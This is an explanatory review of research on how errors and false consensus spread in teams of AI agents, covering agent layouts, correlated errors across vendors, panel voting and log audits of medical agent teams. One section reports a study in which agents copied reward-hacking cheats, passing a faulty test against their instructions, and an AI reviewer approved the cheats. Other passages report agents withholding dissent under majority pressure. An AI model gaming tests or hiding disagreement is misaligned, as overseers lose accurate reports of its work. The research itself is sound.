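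The effect of an error also depends on how many agents receive it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six layouts, including a chain, a vote and a debate, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when they planted a factual error in the input that all the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when the same kind of error reached only one agent. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. All three models were versions of Qwen, and Yu and colleagues leave mixed teams to future work.

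Once the old freight figure is in the table that later models rely on, it is a shared error, which is far more damaging according to these results. Extra evidence can help even if only one agent gets it. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to a single well-chosen agent, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and increased the text the models had to process by 16%.

### How the layout changes the spread

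In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. They tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. Two arrange the agents in a chain, two in a star, where a coordinating model deals with all the others, and two in a mesh, where the agents read one another's messages. In five of the six, every agent adopted the notice, even in teams that included a reviewer or a quality checker. The notice moved down the chains one agent at a time, while in the meshes it reached nearly every agent within three messages.

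Agents should normally rely on their own instructions, so planting an error there was a severe test. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final output in most of their settings.

Their mathematical model explains why the meshes were so fast. Suppose each agent that has adopted a false claim has a probability *β* of passing it to a given colleague in one round. If *k* of the agents that this colleague reads have adopted the claim, then:

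chance of adopting it = 1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*

For the mesh, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37. An agent that reads one message containing the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it, and an agent that reads three has a 75% chance (1 − 0.63³). Their model counts each message as a separate attempt at persuasion, although all three may repeat the same notice. Agreement that comes from a single notice is a false consensus, but it can look convincing to an operator who counts how many models agree.

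In the star networks, where one model coordinates the others, an error that Xie and colleagues planted in the coordinating model spread to every agent. An error planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A coordinating model can contain its workers' errors, but its own errors also get into its report to the operator.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared layouts without planting any errors, testing 260 combinations of model, layout and task with matched computing budgets. It estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and the system simply joined their results, but only 4.4-fold under a coordinating model.

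These numbers are easy to misread. They estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination, based on the text of the agents' logs, and do not mean that the teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. For wrong answers, Kim and colleagues use a simpler ratio:

error amplification = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

By this measure, the layouts came out at about 1.1 to 1.3, so the differences between them were far smaller. The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a coordinating model 63.1%, so the team failed 0.57 times as often (0.369 ÷ 0.651). On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, one agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and agents working separately 17.0%, so the separate agents failed 1.92 times as often. The analyst's report contains both kinds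 of work. Several models can research freight, wages and energy at the same time, but extracting, computing and writing have to happen in order.

Agents that work on different parts of a task also don't check one another. As *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out, they provide no redundancy, and the whole is right only if every part is right. If four agents each independently get their part right 95% of the time, all four parts are right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Adding a fifth agent for a fifth cost category lowers that to 77%.

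### Cheating that spreads between agents

A wrong figure can spread because later models don't detect the error. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Reward hacking spread even though every agent had instructions against it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

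The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program anyway or by stopping to report the problem. It could also cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Among agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

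An AI reviewer read 172 cheats and approved only one, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. They could still see from the rejected program how to pass the test. This is a reason for operators to be careful about pasting one model's rejected draft into another model's window as an example of what to avoid. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, but has not run that test.

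When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about a cheat that had no label yet, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. A note in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a different problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, so starting a new conversation removed most of the difference.

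Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When Vaid repeated the main test on other models, every OpenAI model copied the cheat to some degree, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is limited evidence for adding another vendor's model to a team, because Vaid reports no teams with mixed vendors. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so which vendor's model resists may depend on the version and the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

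### Reading only the final report

An analyst who reads only the final report gets the version in which errors are hardest to see, along with a reviewing model's approval. That approval was weak evidence of accuracy in Singh and Pawar's unchecked chain, where wrong figures were present in 65.9% of cases before the Reviewer read the draft and in 60.7% afterwards. An approval may mean only that the draft is consistent with itself, and the analyst has to know what material the reviewing model was given to judge whether it means more.

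An analyst who copies text between vendors' windows sees the extraction table before any other model uses it. Tools that pass results along automatically save the copying but remove this chance to check the table. Comparing the few most important figures with the filings at this stage requires no arithmetic or searching through prose. It takes a few minutes, during which the other sessions have to wait. It won't catch mistakes that a later model introduces, so the analyst should still recompute the growth rates that the conclusions depend on.

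Errors that the analyst finds late take more work to remove. Xie and colleagues corrected a planted error at different points in a team's work and counted the rounds of contaminated text that had already built up. The average was 1.0 for corrections at the second step and 3.9 at the sixth. In the cost report, if the analyst changed $41.2 million to $38.7 million only in the last draft, the growth rate, the phrase "nearly flat" and any advice based on it would remain. It is safer to correct the extraction table and run the later steps again.

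Flagging an error doesn't remove it. Xie and colleagues built a filter that screens messages between agents and blocks false claims, then tested it by planting errors. With all its parts working, the filter kept the error out of the final output in at least 89% of runs. When it screened messages but didn't block them, it kept the error out in 3.1% of runs, barely more than the 2.2% with no filter.

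## Tests of whether models from different vendors catch each other's errors

In the cost report, the reviewing model approved the old freight figure because it wasn't given the filings. Giving it the filings helps only if it doesn't repeat the extraction model's mistake when processing them. Researchers have tested how likely different models are to make the same mistake, mostly by giving many models the same questions and comparing which ones they get wrong.

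### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Most of its data came from two public leaderboards, which record how each model answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. The paper measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford with 71 models, the average was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would have matched 33% of the time. On a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Matching errors are worse for an operator than differing ones, because the models don't disagree in a way that would reveal the mistake.

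When two models both got a question wrong, sharing a vendor raised the chance that they gave the same wrong answer by only 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, after adjusting for the models' accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues estimate that on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different vendors match on 60% of their shared errors, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate match on 74%. An operator who pays for the best model from each of two vendors therefore gets fewer errors, but a larger share of the models' shared errors will match. Some of these matches may be correct answers that the answer key wrongly counts as errors.

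Using two vendors doesn't always mean using two different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models.

They also used one model's answers to grade the other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same one. Likewise, a reviewing model would approve the old freight figure if it would have picked that figure too.

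Software engineers hoped for independent errors long before language models existed. In *multiversion programming*, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a missile-defense program, then ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, and in a few cases eight did, far more than independent failures would have produced. Some of the programmers had made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, so their programs failed on the same inputs. Voting can still help,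 but engineers who multiply the separate failure rates will overestimate the benefit.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The *effective number of votes* is how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel of correlated ones. To derive it, score each judge 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and call the variance of that score *v*. The average score of *n* independent judges has a variance of *v* ÷ *n*, so it becomes steadier as judges join. For *k* judges whose errors have a mean correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is:

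(*v* ÷ *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives:

effective number of votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes. If *r* is 1, they are worth one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured *r*, the correlation between models' errors, for nine models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The mean *r* was 0.391, so the panel had 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes.

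| Judges | Effective votes at a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

An analyst who asks three such models instead of one gains about two-thirds of a vote. Asking six more adds only half a vote in total.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. On two similar sets of items, the best member outscored the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and this simulated panel was right about 94% of the time on the first set. Cleverer ways of combining the real judges' votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even with access to the correct answers.

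All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). The panel was right far less often on the rest, so unanimous agreement is still some evidence that an answer is correct. But an analyst who skipped checking the unanimous items would have accepted 29 wrong answers, and nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

The results might be better for a cost report than for these test items. Kohli drew the items in equal numbers from those on which people disagreed a little, a moderate amount and a lot. On the most disputed items, a model marked "wrong" may share a reasonable minority reading, whereas a restated freight figure has one right value. Ambiguity can't fully explain the results, though, because human annotators had 5.79 effective votes on the same items. The nine models also had about two effective votes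 on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot responses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer versions have replaced most of the other judges. The trend with accuracy that Kim and colleagues found suggests that newer models won't be any less correlated, but that is an extrapolation.

Adding many more models hardly helped. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave the same kinds of items to 32 models and got 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on three tasks. The panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people at reproducing the spread of human opinion, for example that 60% of people chose one label and 30% another. A large panel is therefore slightly more useful for estimating how disputed an item is than for deciding which label is right.

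Li and colleagues then scored every possible panel of five and of seven models. The most accurate five or seven models never made the best panel. Replacing one or two of them raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the panel's errors more varied. The dropped models ranked in the top six individually but largely repeated each other, while their replacements ranked 15th or lower. These gains are small and would probably shrink on new items, because Li and colleagues measured them on the same items they used to pick the panels. An operator would also need a large set of questions with known answers to find the right replacement.

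### When voting beats the best model

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), a majority vote beat the panel's strongest member in only 9.98% of all the three-model panels that could be formed from about 30 models. The share rose to 18.71% when the strongest member was chosen using separate questions, which is closer to an operator's position. In every panel, at least one other member correctly answered some question that the strongest member got wrong, but the other two models often outvoted the one that was right.

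Choosing models because they seem different does not reliably fix the problem. In that audit, one common measure of diversity had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the models' average inaccuracy, so a panel can score as diverse mainly because its members are inaccurate.

Voting works much better on mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from four vendors (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Moonshot) solve each problem separately and took the most common answer. On 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the panel got 70.0% right with one attempt per model, while taking the most common answer from 32 attempts by Alibaba's model alone got 43.3% right. On another set of 500 problems, all four models agreed on 85%, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time.

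Liu measured an error correlation of 0.47 between models from different vendors, which is higher than in Kohli's panel. But Liu's models were answering mathematics problems, where a wrong answer can be almost any number. If two of four models are right and the other two make different mistakes, the right answer gets two votes and each wrong answer gets one. The effective number of votes only reflects whether a judge is wrong, so it understates the value of a panel whose wrong answers differ.

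Liu turns this into a formula for the errors that no vote can reveal. Suppose that one wrong answer is more tempting than the rest, and that a model that errs picks it with probability *s*. For *M* models:

chance that all agree on the tempting wrong answer = chance that all are wrong × *s*^*M*

When four models are all wrong, they all give the tempting answer about once in 600 cases if *s* is 0.2 and about two-thirds of the time if *s* is 0.9.

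Multiple-choice questions raise *s* because they have few wrong options. Unanimous panels were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. In some of the unanimous errors on GPQA, Liu found that every model had applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the default textbook unit. However, the panel got only 37% of GPQA and 46% of MMLU-Pro right overall, about half what models of this generation usually score, so a fault in the setup or the grading may have added to the shared errors.

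The freight figure is a tempting wrong answer of this kind. Every model that takes last year's costs from the old filing will calculate 3.4%. A slip in the division could produce any number, so other models would be unlikely to repeat it. Asking several models therefore protects well against slips but poorly against misleading documents.

Liu also found that errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between different models in Alibaba's Qwen family, and 0.47 between models from different vendors. Most of the reduction came from changing models, even within one vendor's family. Liu concedes that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. Liu's main comparison is with repeated attempts by one model, which are easier to beat than the best of the four models.

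Averaging models' ratings also works less well when the models differ in ability. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a plain average of several models' ratings scored 0.58 on one task, compared with 0.63 for the best single model and 0.65 for a weighted average. Finding the weights requires items with known answers, and the weights don't carry over well between tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best judge of whether a summary stuck to its source, but one of the worst judges of whether the summary was complete.

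When models rate work on a scale, a panel can also improve on its members because one model's overly low ratings can offset another's overly high ones. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had models grade German law exams from 0 to 18 points and measured agreement with expert graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With a grading rubric and a sample solution, a panel of three large open models scored 0.881 in public law when it used the middle grade, while its best member scored 0.790. In criminal law, a panel of smaller models that used the lowest grade scored 0.488, while its best member scored 0.336. Without the rubric and the solution, the panels gave little or no improvement.

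These are some of the largest gains for any panel, but they come from only 16 scripts in public law and 71 in criminal law. The best rule also differed between the panels, so an operator would have to know in advance whether to take the middle grade or the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-5 alone scored 0.911 and 0.599, higher than any of these panels. Expert grades are also an imperfect standard. In *GPBAM* (2026), Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues cite an exercise in which many markers regraded the same law exams, and the harshest and most generous grades for each answer differed by 6.47 points on average.

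Models' errors offset each other only if they go in different directions, and often they don't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested five judges on seven sets of items with ordered scores. On every set, the judges agreed more closely with each other than with the correct scores. In 31 of the 35 combinations of judge and set, the scores were off in the same direction, so an average of such judges would be too.

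### Pooling findings from several reviewers

An operator who has two models review a draft doesn't have to let them vote. The alternative is to pool their findings, so that anything either model flags goes on the list. If only one of two models questions the freight figure, a vote is tied, but the pooled list still contains it. For two reviewers:

errors on the pooled list = errors A found + errors B found − errors both found

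Even a weak second reviewer, or one whose errors correlate with the first's, can't remove a real error from the list, but it can add false alarms that the operator has to read.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested pooling reviews on 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each had five planted errors, 150 in total. The reviewers were Claude in a new session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models. In the main comparison, each piece received two reviews.

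| Reviewers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

In a single review each, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85. If they had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96. The counts imply a correlation of 0.31 between their misses, slightly lower than for Kohli's panel.

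The 14-point gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than from using a different vendor. GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. On the 29 pieces for which Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. A single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, scored no higher than one by Claude in a new session.

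The best reviewer depended on the type of work. Song scored each review by combining the share of planted errors it found with the share of its findings that were correct. On the tutorials, every outside review condition scored higher than every condition in which Claude reviewed its own work, but on code, Claude in a new session scored highest. Asking Claude to check a second time in the same conversation gave the lowest overall score of the ten conditions.

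Pooling gives the operator a lot to read. In the single reviews, about 70% of the findings by Claude and GPT-5.4 matched no planted error, although some may have been real faults that nobody planted. Severity labels were little help in sorting them, because the outside models labeled 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of the others. Mixing vendors also produced false alarms caused by gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. These made up about 9% of the outside models' unmatched findings, and in most of them the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist.

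Song audited the records and disclosed several problems with them. The Claude reviews have no raw output, only files that a Claude session wrote afterwards, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. In one run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song excluded that run, along with 14 failed sessions by the outside models, and treats the remaining Claude records as unverified.

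The scoring also has problems. A program matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It gave credit for a correct line number even if the finding described something else. The keywords were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have given Claude too little credit. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline result uses the best run. Across the possible pairings of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. The mixed pairs' advantage looks fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain.

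Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report the opposite result for code review. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone had a combined score of 0.365, and adding a second model's findings lowered it to between 0.304 and 0.333. They conclude that the models mostly find the same bugs and that the second one adds false alarms. Their figures don't fit this explanation. The share of bugs found fell from 29.3% to between 19.5% and 22.6%, but adding findings can't reduce the number of bugs found. The share of findings that were correct rose, whereas more false alarms would have lowered it. Keeping only the findings that both models reported would produce this pattern, so the study may have tested something closer to requiring agreement than to pooling, which makes it weak evidence against pooling.

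The same study gives a reason to be cautious about tests that use planted errors. Haiku scored 0.847 on code with bugs that Kumar and colleagues had inserted, but 0.066 on real bug fixes, which were much longer and touched several files. Part of the drop may come from the answer key, which a program made by counting every changed section of a fix as a bug. But real errors are probably harder to find than the ones Song planted.

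### Real bugs, several models and a person

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, asked AI agents to review 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had a bug that a person later confirmed and fixed, but the agents were not told there was one. Claude Opus 5 did best, identifying the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. The best result five months earlier was 47.7%, and vendors have released newer models since. Results were up to 25.5% lower on private company code, where a reviewer more often needs to know the project.

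Yang and colleagues also compared several ways of spending more on a review. In the merged versions, a coordinating agent combined three separate reviews into one ranked list.

| Review | Bugs in the top five comments | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one review | 57.3% | $1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, three reviews merged | 60.8% | $6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, merged | 59.8% | $6.2 |
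| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked for a more comprehensive list | 62.7% | $1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, one review | 71.9% | $3.0 |

Three reviews by one model did slightly better than one review from each of three models, but the one-point difference could easily be chance. Asking a single model to report more findings and rank them did better than either, at about a quarter of the cost. Using the strongest model made by far the largest difference.

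The coordinating agent could drop findings and only the top five comments counted, so this test does not measure the effect of pooling alone. The merged lists from different models were also shorter than those from one model, so the agent may have discarded correct findings that only one reviewer made. An operator who reads the three reviews separately avoids that loss but has more to read.

Some errors went undetected because every model read the same misleading text. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the description of the change both described what the code was supposed to do. The code didn't do it, but all the models approved the faulty line. Using another vendor's model doesn't help if it also relies on the author's account of the code. A note in the analyst's filings that wrongly called the old freight figure final could mislead every model in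 the same way.

Human reviewers and agents tended to catch different problems. The humans were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the agents at spotting severe bugs. Yang and colleagues report that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs, and humans and Claude Opus 5 together caught 82.1%.

The human score of 50% comes from how the test was built and doesn't measure skill. Half of the bugs were ones that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, and the other half were ones that people found only afterwards, so humans score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs the reviewers had missed, which makes the combined figure 50% + 0.5 × 64.2%, or 82.1%. This total would be different for a project whose reviewers catch more or fewer bugs, and the test excludes bugs that nobody has found.

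The 64.2% is the more useful number because it shows that an agent can find many of the faults that a person misses. The 82.1% combines the agent's results with those of human reviewers who had worked without its comments. It relies on the assumption that the reviewers would have read the code just as carefully with the agent's findings already in front of them.

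## Log audits of how disagreement is lost before a person sees it

Suppose the analyst gives the filings to a panel of four models, and one of them accounts for the restatement. It answers 10.1%, while the other three answer 3.4%. The disagreement would alert an analyst who saw all four answers, but many systems show each model the others' answers and then pass on a single result, so the 10.1% can be lost before the analyst sees it.

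The model with the right answer may switch to 3.4% after reading the others' answers. If it doesn't switch, it loses the vote three to one. A coordinating model may write that freight costs were "broadly flat" without mentioning that one model disagreed. Or the right answer may never come up, because a model that couldn't open the newer filing used the old one and didn't report the problem. In each case, the analyst sees a false consensus. Models that all make the same mistake also produce a false consensus, but when an objection was made and then lost, researchers can look for it in the logs.

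### An audit of 14,400 medical cases

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, searched the logs of AI teams that imitate a meeting of medical specialists. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from each of six medical test sets, three text-only and three with images such as X-rays and tissue slides. They ran each question through six team designs, using four models for each type of question, for 14,400 cases in total.

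The designs combine the agents' opinions in different ways. In ColaCare and MedAgents, a coordinating agent summarizes the specialists' views, and the specialists review the summary until they agree or run out of rounds. In MAC, a supervisor agent decides when an open discussion has reached consensus. MDAgents recruits larger teams for harder questions, and HealthcareAgent puts a first analysis through safety reviews before a final decision. In ReConcile, the agents read each other's answers and then vote, and confident answers count for more.

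Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 list the failures in 720 logs, and two clinical experts sorted those failures into ten types. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then audited every case, checking for these failures at fixed points without taking part in the discussion.

Agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence in 98.42% of cases. In 28.76% of cases, the step that combined the answers relied on an agent's role, such as "radiologist", instead of checking the image or text. In 5.11%, the team kept the majority's wrong answer even though an agent in the minority had given the correct one.

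The 98.42% figure includes any case where repetition happened even once, even if an agent was sticking to a right answer without looking at the evidence again. It shows that discussion rarely involved a fresh look at the case, but not that it made the answers worse. The 5.11% figure is a clearer sign of harm, because in those cases a minority had the right answer and the team lost it. But it is a share of all audited cases, including those with no correct minority to suppress, so the chance of losing a correct minority answer once it appears must be higher.

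Zhu and colleagues tested the auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, by having three medical experts judge 200 cases it had flagged as failures and 200 it had passed. A majority of the experts rejected 48 of the flagged failures and found failures in 6 of the passed cases. False alarms outnumber misses in this sample, but the auditor passes far more cases than it flags, so it may miss more failures overall than these counts suggest. If the same error rates applied to suppressed minorities, then in 1,000 cases the auditor would flag 51, of which 39 would be real, and miss another 28. The true rate would be nearer 6.7% than 5.11%. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the four models under audit, so it may have shared some of the mistakes it was supposed to find.

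Each run used only one model. The "radiologist", the "surgeon" and the coordinating agent were copies of it with different instructions, so their titles added no knowledge. ReConcile was introduced as a way for diverse models to reach consensus, but here it also ran on copies of one model. Models from different vendors might repeat each other less, since their errors are somewhat less correlated, but this audit didn't test them together.

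### A correct reading that lost the vote

In one published case, a radiology image showed enlarged ventricles. The agent in the radiology role identified the enlargement, but two other agents read the ventricles as normal. When the system combined the readings into one answer, it kept "normal" because that reading had two votes, and the final answer was wrong. A summary that reported the split would have given a clinician a reason to look at the image.

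In another case, about a CT scan of the pelvis, two specialist agents kept answer A in the second round, but the coordinating agent followed the radiology agent and chose B. In the earlier case, the radiology agent had lost to two votes. Neither system re-examined the image. Telling a coordinating model to defer to the relevant specialist or to the majority would therefore change which errors get through without making it check anything.

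A vote count can miss some disagreements. On one cancer question, three specialists all chose option E but used incompatible rules to classify the lymph nodes, and the coordinating agent described the conflict as a difference in terminology. Similarly, two models could both give the analyst 10.1%, one from the restated filing and the other through two mistakes that cancel out.

These failures became much more common in later rounds. At the first summary, the auditor found suppressed correct minorities in 3.75% of checks, compared with 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. Neglected contradictions rose from 3.39% at the first summary to 69.79% at the third. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agents increasingly treat earlier discussion as already verified. That may be right, but harder cases may also explain part of the increase, because several of the designs stop as soon as the agents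 agree and only disputed cases reach a third round. Either way, an operator who learns that the models needed three rounds to agree has a good reason to open the log.

### Whether a model that gives in has changed its mind

A log records what a model stated, which may differ from what it worked out. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. A model has to identify Spain to reach Madrid, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. The model first answered alone. Scripted agents then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. When it switched to the wrong answer, Ni and Zou looked for traces of Spain inside the model as it began its new answer.

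They could do this because a language model processes text in layers. Each layer passes on a long list of numbers, *h*, and after the last layer the model converts the list into a score for every word or part of a word that could come next. The *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an earlier layer's numbers are leading towards. It uses a table of numbers, *J*, that describes how small changes at that layer affect the last layer on average, calculated from ordinary text:

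word scores at a layer = output conversion of (*J* × *h*)

An older method, the *logit lens*, applies the output conversion to *h* directly. Ni and Zou measured how often Spain was among the 100 highest-scoring entries, out of at least 128,000, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated country. A score near 0 means Spain appeared about as often as the unrelated country, and the maximum is 1.

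They tested four open models, each against three scripted agents. They also repeated the test with the model's first answer replaced by "(answer submitted)" in the transcript.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace score, visible | Trace score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
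| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The trace scores, which cover only the times when a model gave in, show that models often still represented the premise of their first answer while stating the majority's answer. Logit lens scores in the same layers were much lower, at 0.06 or less when the first answer was visible and up to about 0.15 when it was hidden. When the first answer was hidden, the model could not read it back, so it must have worked out the premise again from the question.

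Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer had such a large effect because that answer had been anchoring the model. The transcript had contained the model's own "Madrid" and three claims of "Rome", and hiding its answer left only the three wrong ones. Llama adopted the wrong answer less often when its own was hidden, so the effect depends on the model. It also depends on the question, since three of the four models never adopted the wrong answer on questions about capitals. Models mostly did so on less familiar facts, such as people's birthplaces or universities.

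Ni and Zou stress that a trace of Spain is not a belief that the answer is Madrid. To test whether the trace still affected the answer, they artificially strengthened it. This brought back the original answer in 41% of attempts with the smaller Qwen model and 19% with the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened the trace of an unrelated place. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. A low score doesn't prove that a model was persuaded either, because the traces also mostly vanished when a coordinator told the models which answer to give and no one offered any argument.

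The lens needs access to a model's internal numbers, which a chat window does not provide. Even with that access, the lens might not help an operator much. When copies of each model debated freely, votes based on the internal traces were no more accurate in the first round of discussion than votes based on the stated answers.

### When a minority can still win

Losing a minority answer matters most when keeping it would have changed the outcome. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, use a mathematical model to work out when a few correct agents can win over a mistaken team. It has three rates:

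- *c*, the withholding rate, is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a*, the internalization rate, is how often an agent that does so also adopts that answer privately.
- *γ*, the net correction rate, is how much more often agents who see disagreement move from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

When nearly everyone is wrong, the number of agents who privately hold the right answer changes in each round by this factor:

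growth = 1 − *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *γ*

The first product is the share of correct agents who go along with the majority and end up adopting its answer. The second is the net gain from those who speak up. The minority grows if the factor is above 1, which requires a withholding rate below a critical value:

*c** = *γ* ÷ (*γ* + *a*)

Suppose *γ* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4. The critical rate is then 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 33%. The correct minority grows by 8% per round if agents withhold 20% of the time, but shrinks by 10% if they withhold half the time. The formula assumes that each agent sees at least three others. If each sees only one, there is no majority and therefore no critical rate.

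Mansuri and colleagues tested this on a hiring decision with two candidates. A briefing that all five agents could read listed three good points about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger. The agents' private notes held the rest of the evidence, which favored the stronger candidate when combined. Up to three agents had enough notes to get the answer right alone. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation, could share one note, and gave its private answer in response to a separate query. The study tested nine models, and each team consisted of copies of one model.

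The further a team's withholding rate rose above its critical rate, the less discussion helped. The pattern also appeared on a set of similar puzzles and a set of medical diagnoses, but it was unclear on questions that required combining several documents. Agents withheld more when instructed to value cohesion and less when instructed to be honest. The paper mostly shows the sizes of these effects in charts, without exact figures.

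A further experiment with four models tested cause and effect. The gain from discussion nearly disappeared when the software replaced every agent's public answer with the majority's. Publishing every agent's private answer instead increased the gain only for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. In the other three models, private and public answers already matched, so little disagreement was hidden.

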